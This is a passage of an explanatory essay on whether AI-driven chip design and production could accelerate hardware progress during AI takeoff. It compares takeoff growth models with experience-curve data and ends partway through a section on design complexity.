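# What experience curves imply about hardware feedback loops in AI takeoff

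## What are a hardware feedback loop and an experience curve?

In a hardware feedback loop, artificial intelligence (AI) helps improve computer chips or make more of them, and those chips run more or better AI, which helps with the next chips. AI takeoff is a possible period in which AI capabilities rise very fast because AI does the work of improving AI. Some researchers who model takeoff expect hardware feedback loops to make hardware improve faster and faster.

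An experience curve is a pattern in manufacturing in which the cost of making one more unit tends to fall by about the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Engineers first reported the pattern in aircraft production, and later studies found it in shipbuilding, machine tools, chemicals and semiconductors.

Experience curves are relevant to hardware feedback loops because chips are manufactured products. If AI speeds up chipmaking, the cost of computing will change, and we can compare that change with long cost records for chips and many other products.

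### One chip, from design to use

In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for inference, which means running a trained language model to answer requests (OpenAI, 2026). Its path from idea to data centre is fairly typical of an AI chip.

The path starts with design. Designers set out requirements, write an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and use software to turn that model into a physical layout, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They design for a particular process node, a named generation of chip manufacturing technology. Jalapeño's node is a 3-nanometre process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

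AI can contribute directly here, as it did in this case. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes models that explored alternative designs, shortened the rounds of checking, and helped improve the arithmetic circuits so that the chip could hold more computing power. The team went from initial design to tape-out, the handover of a finished layout for manufacture, in nine months. IAPS puts the usual design time for an advanced AI chip at a year or longer. But OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close work between hardware and software engineers, and it doesn't say how much each contributed, so outsiders can't tell how many of the saved months came from AI.

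The photomasks come next, and they work like custom stencils for light. Light bends as it passes through fine patterns, so mask-makers draw shapes that differ from the ones they want on the chip, and the distortion then turns them into the intended shapes. Better AI could plausibly compute these corrections faster or more accurately.

The masks then go to a fab, a factory that makes chips. Workers and machines there coat a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through the mask, and etch away material where the pattern has left gaps. They repeat this in layers over hundreds of steps, forming trillions of transistors on a wafer. Some chips come out faulty. The percentage without defects is called the yield, and a higher yield lowers the cost of each working chip, because a faulty chip uses as much wafer space and machine time as a good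 one. Machines already do almost all of this work, while human engineers oversee it, maintain it and look for ways to make it more efficient. AI could take over some of the search for efficiencies, for example by spotting a drifting machine sooner or finding a better setting for one of the steps. It could also help develop the next process node.

The wafer then goes to packaging, usually at another plant, where workers and machines cut it into individual chips, test them and enclose the good ones. In advanced packaging, engineers place several chips side by side or stack them, typically putting processors next to fast memory. AI could help decide how to divide a design among smaller chips, a choice that affects both yield and speed.

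For Jalapeño, the manufacturer Celestica contributes the circuit boards and racks. In August, OpenAI planned to start installing the chips in its computing infrastructure by the end of 2026. AI can still help after a chip is finished, by writing the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on it. OpenAI reported that for selected parts of one model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those of human experts. This is a software improvement that needs no new mask or wafer, so it arrives far sooner than anything that has to pass through a fab.

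### The chip technology loop and the chip production loop

Suppose a fab makes 100,000 chips a month. Its owner could double the computing power it ships by switching to a design that is twice as fast or by building a second fab. These two options require almost entirely different work.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, bases its account of hardware on this difference in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that makes chips better, and the better chips run more or better AI. This is the work researchers do at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which fabricates them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their patterns. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and chips, and the chips run AI that builds more of both. This work includes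 mining, transport, construction and running the factories day to day.

The loops also differ in their delays, which Forethought expects to be months for the technology loop and years for the production loop. The production loop requires new fabs. Research in the technology loop is mental work, but fabs still have to adopt each new technique and print a stock of chips. A new chip design can often go straight to an existing production line, whereas a better ASML machine has to be built and installed first.

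A rise in yield increases the number of chips, but it fits better with technology because it comes from research and needs no new construction.

### What "closing the loop" means

Companies that announce hardware loops tend to speak of one thing where there are three.

Closing the loop can mean using a product to improve its own successor. Ricursive Intelligence, a company founded by two former Google researchers, aims to do this. The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI on its own* (2026) reports its founders' argument that AI can design better chips, which will produce better AI, and so on. OpenAI similarly notes that the models it serves to users also help improve the hardware for future models.

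A hardware feedback loop can also mean that one organisation designs, makes and uses its own chips. The chip industry has alternated between combining these stages and separating them. MacroPolo's *Inside an AI Chip* contrasts firms such as Intel and Samsung, which design, fabricate and package chips in-house, with "fabless" firms, which design chips and pay others to make them. Terafab, which Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Texas, would go further than most by combining processors, memory and advanced packaging in one facility. Fortune (2026) reported in August that its first phase would cost more than $16.8 billion.

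The remaining meaning of "hardware feedback loop" is a shorter time between design, fabrication and use. Musk wants a single building where engineers can make a mask, make the chip, test it and make another mask. Wccftech quotes him as calling this "an incredibly fast recursive loop". In remarks that Jon Peddie Research published, Ricursive's Anna Goldie promises to cut design cycles "from years to weeks".

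These do not always occur together. Intel both designed and fabricated chips long before AI could help with either. Jalapeño had a short design cycle even though OpenAI, Broadcom, TSMC and Celestica are separate companies. In August 2026, OpenAI described Jalapeño's successor as deep in development, when Jalapeño itself was still months from installation. OpenAI's models were helping to design chips by then, but any AI work on the successor must have run almost entirely on other hardware.

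### Wright's law

Experience curves are usually traced to a 1936 paper by Theodore P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. Wright plotted the cost of an aeroplane against its number in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the points fell along a straight line. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that Wright had little data, with one series ending before the 150th aircraft and another before the 40th. Wright thought costs fell because workers became more proficient, design changes disrupted them less often, set-up time was spread over more units, and better tooling let less skilled people do the job.

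The idea was not wholly new. According to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, military planners were already using something like it at least a decade earlier, and Wright took care not to call the result a learning curve. The neutral name Wright's law has the same advantage, since it does not commit anyone to a cause. The law is

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−w)

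where cumulative production is everything made so far, and w is the experience exponent, a positive number that sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−w). The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−w).

If w = 0.32, then 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80 and the learning rate is about 20%. At that rate, if the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 2,000th costs about $80, the 4,000th $64 and the 8,000th $51. After ten doublings, at roughly the millionth unit, the cost is $11. Each further 20% cut therefore takes twice as many units as the one before. Values near this were once a rule of thumb in the aircraft industry, and the RAND study *An Airframe Production Function* examined that rule under the names "Minus One-third Curve" and "Eighty Per Cent Curve".

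Some products have improved faster. Mishina examined Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber, where direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, a nearly tenfold drop in three years. A simple fit gives w = 0.472, or 27.9% fewer hours per doubling, though Mishina shows that such a fit is statistically shaky.

*An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a review of the early literature, describes Wright's own version as a claim about the average labour cost of all the aircraft made so far. Most later work uses the cost of the latest unit instead, which can cause confusion. If the average follows the law, then after the first few units the cost of the latest one falls with the same exponent w and is 1 − w times the average (68% of it when w is 0.32).

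### Moore's law and its generalisation

Gordon Moore's forecast was originally about the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. Adding components spread the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also lowered the yield. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, put the lowest-cost number at 50 and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. His evidence was a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Doubling every year from one component in 1959 gives 65,536 in 1975.

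The same article also forecast that by 1970 a component would cost a tenth as much to manufacture, a fall of about 37% a year.

Later researchers used the name "generalised Moore's law" for the pattern in which a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. For AI chips, the relevant cost is the cost of a given amount of computation, since a chip's price can rise while computing gets cheaper. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, finds that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, so the same computation costs about 24% less each year.

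Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, and the generalised Moore's law relates it to time. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because each implies the other when cumulative production grows at a constant rate, as Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) explain in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* For example, if w = 0.32 and cumulative production doubles every two years, cost falls 20% every two years, or 10.5% a year, and both laws fit the cost data perfectly.

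Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law make different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose cumulative production starts to double every year. If Wright's law holds and production is the cause, cost now falls 20% a year, and a $100 product costs $11 after ten years. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost continues to fall 10.5% a year, and the product costs $33. If a plant instead makes the same number of units every year, each doubling of the cumulative total takes twice as long as the last, so Wright's law predicts that progress will slow. An experience curve yields accelerating progress only if production grows at an accelerating rate.

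### Level shifts, rate changes and acceleration

The table shows what might happen if performance per dollar doubles in each period of fixed length and someone closes a hardware feedback loop in period 3.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Level shift | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Rate change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 108 | 324 |
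| Acceleration | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 240 | 1,440 |

A level shift is a one-time gain after which the old pace resumes. In the table, performance quadruples in period 3 and then goes back to doubling, so it stays exactly one period ahead of the old trend. A rate change is a lasting change of pace, here from doubling to tripling. In the bottom row, the pace keeps rising, from tripling to quadrupling and beyond.

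In period 3 the level shift looks best, at 16 against 12, and a rate change looks exactly like acceleration. Only later periods distinguish them. Recent evidence about AI and chips has the same problem. OpenAI measured Jalapeño at 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt, at peak, as the systems it chose for comparison. That is a large gain, but it comes from one chip at one date, so it could fit any row of the table. Forethought allows for the same ambiguity on a larger scale. It expects a burst of progress when AI first takes over the work in a loop, which may then fade if the loop is too weak.

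Steady exponential improvement can look like acceleration on an ordinary graph. If performance doubles every 2.5 years, each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined, so the curve gets steeper even though the doubling time stays the same. On a logarithmic scale, the same data form a straight line. A single change in the rate puts a kink in that line, while acceleration bends it upward continuously because the doubling time keeps shrinking, for example from 2.5 years to 2 and then to 1.6.

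A feedback loop also does not guarantee acceleration. In 1965, Moore speculated about automated procedures that would turn a logic diagram into a working circuit "without any special engineering", and chip designers now depend on software that runs on earlier chips. Computers thus helped design their successors throughout the period when performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant.

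## How much acceleration do models of AI takeoff expect from hardware?

Computers have helped design chips for decades, but people have done most of the research. In most models of AI takeoff, hardware progress speeds up when AI does this research instead, and in some it becomes infinitely fast within a few years. How closely real chips could follow these projections depends on how quickly chip research gets harder and how long it takes to get from one generation of chips to the next.

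### Doublings that keep getting shorter

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagined machines that could do the work of computer scientists. Computing costs were then halving about every four years, and he assumed that this pace depended on the number of computer scientists. Once the machines matched the whole human research community, the number of researchers would double, so the halving time would drop to two years. Cheaper computing would then make more artificial researchers affordable, and they would shorten the halving time again.

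Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simplified version. Suppose AI does all the research that keeps Moore's law going and runs on the resulting chips. Each doubling of chip speed makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on. These times add up to 4 years, so infinitely many doublings fit before that point, which mathematicians call a singularity.

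The tenth doubling in this series takes about a day and a half, and the twentieth takes two minutes, which is too short for any fab to produce a new generation of chips.

Solomonoff's equations also include spending. If machines equal to the whole computer science community cost $100 million, and someone spends $10 million a year on them, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens this to less than five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to more than 21. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He instead made the more modest forecast that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Even that required computing costs to keep falling exponentially, which they had done only because engineers kept finding radically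 new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

The argument can hold even if progress is much slower than this. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) considered a world where computers produce all the knowledge that makes computers faster. Growth is exponential if computing power increases in proportion to knowledge, but there is a singularity if it increases as the square of knowledge.

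Adding up the time that each generation takes shows why. Suppose the first generation of machines needs 2 years to produce the next. If speed grows in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 10 times as fast as the first, the waits are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Their total passes 10 years at the 83rd generation and keeps growing without limit. But if speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first, the waits total less than 3.3 years, however many generations there are.

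Moravec considered the square because computing power per machine and the number of machines might each grow in proportion to knowledge, which would make total computing power grow as the square of knowledge. In this model, either better machines alone or more machines alone would give only exponential growth. A chip technology loop and a chip production loop could therefore produce a singularity together that neither would produce separately.

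A later note, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, turned the condition into an exponent, which we can call p:

rate of growth of x = x^p

If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Any p above 1 leads to a singularity, but it may be a long way off if p is only slightly above 1. If the singularity is 1 unit of time away when p = 2, it is 10 units away when p = 1.1 and 100 units away when p = 1.01.

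### Research returns

In Solomonoff's equations, a research community of fixed size improves computing by the same percentage every year. Real research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. Recent models account for this with research returns, r, the number of times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research effort so far, and 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do.

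*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses an example to explain why r = 1 is the dividing line. Suppose 200 units of input have led to 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output is reinvested as new input. Input then grows by 2 units, or 1%. Once input reaches 400, growing by 1% takes 4 new units, so output must have doubled to 40 to maintain the same growth rate. If r = 1, output does double when input doubles, so growth is exponential.

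If r = 4, output doubles four times, to 320. A tenth of that is 32, so input now grows by 8%. If r = 0.5, output reaches only about 28 and input grows by 0.7%. A feedback loop exists in all these cases, but progress accelerates only when r is above 1.

World population is a historical example of such acceleration. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and only 40 to double from 3.2 billion. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to the ideas that additional people contributed, such as better ways to farm. They expect r to drop below 1 eventually in any technology, for instance near a physical limit, and so expect any acceleration to be temporary. Population growth has in fact slowed since the 1960s.

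### Forethought's estimate for chips

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in a Forethought note they call rough, start their estimate for chip technology from an r of about 5, which Davidson had earlier derived from past chip research. An r of 5 means that when cumulative research input doubled, computation per dollar doubled about five times, a 32-fold rise.

That figure covers every kind of input to chip research, but the chip technology loop increases only the thinking. Davidson and colleagues assume that thinking makes up 60% of the input, so doubling it alone gives 60% as many doublings as doubling every input would. This lowers r to about 3.

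The next step raises r to about 6. With better chips, a developer can run more AI researchers and train a more capable model. On what the note calls a conservative assumption, doubling computing power doubles both the amount of computation available and the useful work done by each unit of computation, so AI's research output doubles twice. The last step lowers r to about 4, because researchers will have found the easiest improvements first.

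The final 4 is the number of doublings in the research that AI can do, and only half of those come from cheaper computation. If thinking input doubled, computation per dollar would therefore double about twice, to roughly four times its starting level.

The 60% share, the doubling and the final cut are all judgement calls, but r stays above 1 under fairly large changes to them. If we leave out the doubling and make the same proportional cut, r falls from 3 to 2. It would have to fall by more than two thirds from 3 to drop below 1, which could happen if chipmaking is close to fundamental limits, as some experts argue. Davidson and colleagues lower their estimate further in deference to those experts, without saying by how much, and give the chip technology loop a roughly 65% chance of accelerating on its own.

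They are more confident about the chip production loop, at roughly 80%. If robots can do all the work of building and running chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, including twice as many robots. That already gives r = 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

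These odds leave out human bottlenecks such as regulation, so the actual odds of acceleration are lower. The loops can also reinforce each other. In these models their r values add up, so loops with r = 0.6 and r = 0.7 could accelerate together though neither would alone. Software research has its own loop, which the note gives about a 50% chance of accelerating. Adding chip technology raises the odds to 75%, and adding chip production as well raises them to 90%. The increases are fairly small because the same problem could weaken several loops at once. For example, both chip loops would be weaker if extra computing power did not make AI much more intelligent.

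### How much research AI would have to automate

Forethought's estimate applies once AI does all the research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also covers partial automation. Its model is an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The model has a technological feedback loop, which runs through the research sectors, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

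The condition is easiest to see with hardware alone. If r is 5, five doublings of chip performance require one doubling of research. Each doubling of performance therefore raises the amount of research needed to keep up the same pace by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%. The exponent 0.2 is the difficulty parameter for hardware, which equals 1/r.

Now suppose AI does a share s of the research and people do the rest, in the sense that

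research = (human work)^(1 − s) × (AI work)^s

If the number of people and the budget for AI stay the same, doubling chip performance doubles the AI work and multiplies research by 2^s. At 20% automation (s = 0.2), research increases by the same 15% as difficulty, so growth stays exponential. Above 20%, research grows faster than difficulty, so progress accelerates. Each doubling of performance raises the growth rate by about 15% at 40% automation and by about 74% at full automation. At 10% automation, the growth rate falls by about 7% per doubling unless more people join the work.

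The threshold is only 20% because past returns to chip research were high. If r were 2, AI would have to do half of the research. The 20% is a share of all research input, so if thinking is 60% of that input and AI does nothing else, AI would have to do a third of the thinking.

One optimistic assumption in the formula is that enough AI work can always compensate for a shortage of human work. In practice, a few tasks that only people can do might hold up the rest of the work. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't change their result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

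### What the explosion condition leaves out

Growth that meets the condition for being explosive can still be slow for a long time, so meeting it tells us little about the next decade. Suppose AI does 25% of hardware research, just above the threshold, and performance per dollar starts out doubling every 2.5 years. Each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the one before. After ten doublings, which take more than 20 years, the doubling time has fallen only to about 1.8 years. In the equation, performance per dollar reaches infinity after about 73 years.

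The timing of a singularity depends on how much research AI automates and when. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, a singularity arrives within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. Most of the automation in that scenario is in software, so the result isn't a forecast of what hardware could do alone.

The condition also leaves out delays. In the one-sector example above, a better chip contributes to research as soon as it is invented. This simplification is tolerable for software, because a developer can use an improved model almost immediately. Hardware improvements usually have to wait years for manufacturing and construction. This is partly why Chan and colleagues focus on software, even though the central estimates of r they cite for it, between 1.2 and 1.9, are well below Forethought's figure for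 chips. Hardware may have higher returns but still be the slower feedback loop because of these delays.

### Ord's reply

Ord's equations include the delay as a generation time, which is how long a feedback loop takes to get from one generation of a technology to the next. In AI, this might be seconds for a change to the software wrapped around a model, months for better training methods, and decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips.

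Most of the recent models use continuous equations, in which every improvement feeds back at once. With research returns of r = 5 and full automation, the exponent p for hardware is 1.8. (Ord's paper uses r for the exponent p, not for research returns.) If the loop's starting pace would double performance in two years, the continuous equation reaches infinity after 2.5 years. If new chips can join the research only once every two years, performance is 2 times its starting level after two years, 5.5 times after four, 27 times after six and about 400 times after eight. Growth is still extremely fast and accelerating, but performance is finite at every date.

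Ord proves a general theorem about growth in steps like these. It has a singularity if and only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- Performance eventually passes every level if the rounds go on for long enough. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is finite, however large the gains become. To fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the times add up to a finite total. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total is unlimited. If infinitely many rounds do fit, and performance grows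 without limit over those rounds, it passes every level before the time runs out.

A singularity requires both that the rounds take a finite total time and that performance grow without limit. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their total is infinite, so there is no singularity however fast performance grows. If the rounds shrink very slightly faster, so that their total is finite, even gains that get smaller every round can be enough, provided that they add up without limit. Solomonoff's series meets both conditions, since its rounds of 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on have a finite total and each one doubles performance.

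Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. The table shows two loops with the same average doubling time in each round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking rounds: length | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| Shrinking rounds: gain | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Fixed rounds: length | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
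| Fixed rounds: gain | ×2 | ×4 | ×16 | ×256 |
| Average doubling time in both loops | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |

If the pattern continues, the loop with shrinking rounds reaches infinity at year 4. The loop with fixed rounds has improved 8-fold by then and 32,768-fold by year 8, but it never reaches infinity. Both loops have the same average doubling time in each round, so those averages alone can't distinguish them.

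Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they reach a minimum while each generation keeps multiplying performance by the same factor, progress accelerates for a while and then settles into a faster exponential. If each generation of chips doubled performance and the generation time fell from two years to six months, but no further, performance would go from growing by about 41% a year to quadrupling every year. It would keep that pace until it approached some limit on performance.

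This reply is weaker than it may appear, because Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and a loop with a fixed generation time can still grow faster than any exponential if its gains keep getting larger. Ord also warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up in AI research, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year.

However, the theorem weakens the inference from past research returns to a future explosion. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course, and data from a limited period can't determine that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. An r of 5 in the chip record is some evidence for acceleration, but Ord would also want to know how returns are changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

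## How fast have costs fallen with experience across industries?

Forethought's estimate of research returns is based only on chips, whose record is unusual. Transistors and memory chips have become cheaper far faster than most products. They differ from other products mainly in how fast their production grew. Their experience exponents are fairly high, but several ordinary chemicals have similar ones.

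### The spread among 51 products

Lafond and colleagues estimated experience exponents for 51 products, from beer and ammonia to hard drives and wind turbines. The median exponent is about 0.6, so cost fell by about a third with each doubling of cumulative production. Just over half of the products have exponents between those of solar modules (0.38) and transistors (0.85). The table converts the estimates for six products into percentages. DRAM is the main working memory of computers, phenol is an industrial chemical, and polystyrene is a plastic.

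| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth of cumulative production | w | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39.2% | 79.0% | 0.85 | 44.5% |
| Phenol | 7.5% | 9.3% | 0.85 | 44.6% |
| DRAM | 36.0% | 88.5% | 0.68 | 37.6% |
| Solar modules | 11.4% | 37.4% | 0.38 | 23.2% |
| Polystyrene | 5.9% | 23.9% | 0.16 | 10.7% |
| Wind turbines | 3.7% | 42.9% | 0.07 | 4.8% |

Most of the data come from a Santa Fe Institute database of previously published experience curves. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 report by the Boston Consulting Group. Unit costs are often unavailable, so many series record prices instead. Prices can fall faster or slower than costs, for instance when a firm sells cheaply at first to win a market.

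Most records also begin after production did, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much each industry had already made. They assumed that earlier production had grown at the same average rate as in the data. This adds ten times the first recorded year's output to the starting total if growth averaged 10% a year, and a hundred times if it averaged 1%.

This correction helps explain the strangest results, such as milk's exponent of 2.6, which implies an 83% improvement per doubling of cumulative production. But milk's estimated cumulative production rose by only about 70% over the 78 years of data, so it never doubled. The milk series also tracks a measure of performance, not cost. An older survey, Dutton and Thomas (1984), suggests that the correction inflates the exponents. It found that the vast majority of learning rates were between 5% and 40%, as reported in *Wright meets Markowitz*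 (2017), whereas a third of the 51 products are above 40%.

Selection bias probably pushes the figures up too. Researchers have more reason to publish an experience curve for a product that got cheaper, and Lafond and colleagues started from a list of technologies that had all improved significantly, so their dataset can't show how often experience fails to lower costs. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives two examples of such failures. After adjusting for inflation, coal cost about as much as it had in 1890, and electricity from new US nuclear plants had become two or three times as expensive. By contrast, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

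### Sahal's identity

The experience exponent, w, is the number of times cost halves when cumulative production doubles. It is similar to the returns to research, r, but is measured against units produced instead of research, so w can be below 1 even when r is well above 1.

In the transistor data, cumulative production doubled about every 14.3 months, and cost halved about every 16.7 months. Each doubling of production therefore came with 14.3/16.7, or 0.86, halvings of cost. This relationship is known as Sahal's identity, after the researcher who first pointed it out in 1979:

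w = yearly rate of cost decline / yearly growth rate of cumulative production

Both rates have to be logarithmic. For transistors, production growth of 79% a year is a logarithmic rate of 0.582, and a 39.2% fall in cost is a rate of 0.498. Dividing 0.498 by 0.582 gives 0.86, close to the 0.85 that Lafond and colleagues estimated directly from year-to-year changes. For DRAM, 0.446/0.634 gives 0.70, against a direct estimate of 0.68. Dividing the ordinary percentages would give about 0.50 for transistors, which is far too low.

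The identity is exact only if both trends are perfectly steady. It works well in practice because cumulative production is much smoother than yearly production. One good or bad year changes only part of the total. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found trends so regular that Moore's law and Wright's law performed almost equally well. The identity holds whether or not production makes costs fall.

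### Why chips became cheap so fast

Phenol has almost the same exponent as transistors, but its cumulative production grew by only 9% a year, so its cost fell by 7.5% a year, compared with 39% for transistors. The phenol estimate is also less certain, because its 14 years of data cover fewer than two doublings of cumulative production, while the 38 years of transistor data cover 31. Over those 38 years, the cost of a transistor fell by a factor of about 100 million.

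Transistor costs fell faster than those of typical products, and production growth accounts for more of that gap than the exponent does. A product near the middle of the dataset, with an exponent w of 0.6 and cumulative production that grows by about 13% a year, falls in cost by about 7% a year. Its cost would fall by about 10% a year with the transistor's exponent, or by about 30% a year with the transistor's production growth instead.

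How fast costs fall depends on both the growth of cumulative production and the experience exponent. Cumulative production of laser diodes grew by about 128% a year, the fastest of any product in the dataset, but their exponent was only 0.27, so their cost fell by 25% a year. Chips combined unusually fast growth with a fairly high exponent.

A hardware loop that worked only through experience would therefore need very fast growth in production. If w stayed at 0.85, cumulative production would have to more than triple every year for the cost of a transistor to halve twice as often as in the past. AI could also find improvements that require no extra production, which would appear on an experience curve as a rise in w.

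### Have rates of improvement ever risen for long?

Some evidence suggests that progress in information technology has accelerated over the long term. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) covers data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each measured in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, and all of them include only devices that set a new record. In all six, the doubling time shrank by more than chance could plausibly explain.

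The researchers couldn't determine whether the acceleration was continuous or came from a single change in rate. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date fits the data well, although the date is far too uncertain to be meaningful. An exponential that switches once to a faster exponential fits about equally well. This second model scored slightly better in five of the six series, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, but the differences were too small to show which model is right. Nagy and colleagues also warn that a curve that fits past data may not predict future performance.

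Each series also covers several technologies. The one for computing speed, for example, runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Some of the acceleration may have come from switching to technologies that improved faster, so the data do not show that the rate of improvement in chips themselves kept rising.

*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Rieber and a co-author, 2014) gives several examples of chip technologies whose progress slowed. The capacity of a DRAM chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially at the time, but their growth had not clearly sped up.

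### Bends in the experience curve

A learning rate can also change partway through a product's history. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, found that the learning rate rose in five of eight energy-related technologies, including compact fluorescent lamps and installed solar panels. The study links these increases to government programmes that encouraged adoption. But all eight technologies had such programmes, including the three without an increase, so the comparison is weak evidence that the programmes were responsible.

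The yearly rate of cost decline is w times the growth rate of cumulative production (Sahal's identity), so slower growth can cancel out a higher learning rate. If w doubles while the growth rate halves, cost falls at the same yearly rate as before.

*The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature* (Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues) found this pattern in a wide range of technologies, some tracked worldwide and others by country or region. When a technology moved from its early phase to accelerating growth, the learning rate rose in 35 of 49 cases, but the yearly cost decline sped up in only 25 of 51. In the next transition, from accelerating to steady growth, the learning rate rose in 10 of 17 cases and the yearly cost decline sped up in 6 of 19. The samples for this later transition are small, but they provide little support for the idea that costs tend to fall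 at an accelerating rate as technologies mature.

Production growth often slows as a technology matures. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) describes wind and solar power as passing a first peak in growth and then expanding more slowly, with occasional bursts. If growth in a chip production loop slowed in the same way, yearly cost declines would fade unless w rose enough to compensate.

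Long trends can also reverse. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) found that the cost of building US coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, and then levelled off. Pollution controls caused at least part of the rise. Even if construction had kept getting cheaper, electricity would eventually have stopped getting much cheaper, because its cost also depends on the price of coal, which fluctuates without a long-term trend.

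The same thing can happen in any product whose parts improve at different rates. Suppose two components each cost $50, and each doubling of production cuts the cost of one by 30% and the other by 5%. The first doubling lowers the total by 17.5%, the sixth by about 9%, and the eleventh by about 6%. The learning rate falls because the slower-improving component makes up a growing share of the cost. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes this effect in electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. If AI made chip design much cheaper but barely affected the cost of fabrication equipment, the equipment would similarly come to make up most of the combined cost.

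### Why complex designs improve more slowly

Components can also slow each other's improvement when changing one requires changing others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models this as trial and error. An engineer picks a component at random and tries a new version, which also changes the costs of every component that depends on it. The engineer keeps the change only if the total cost of the affected components falls.

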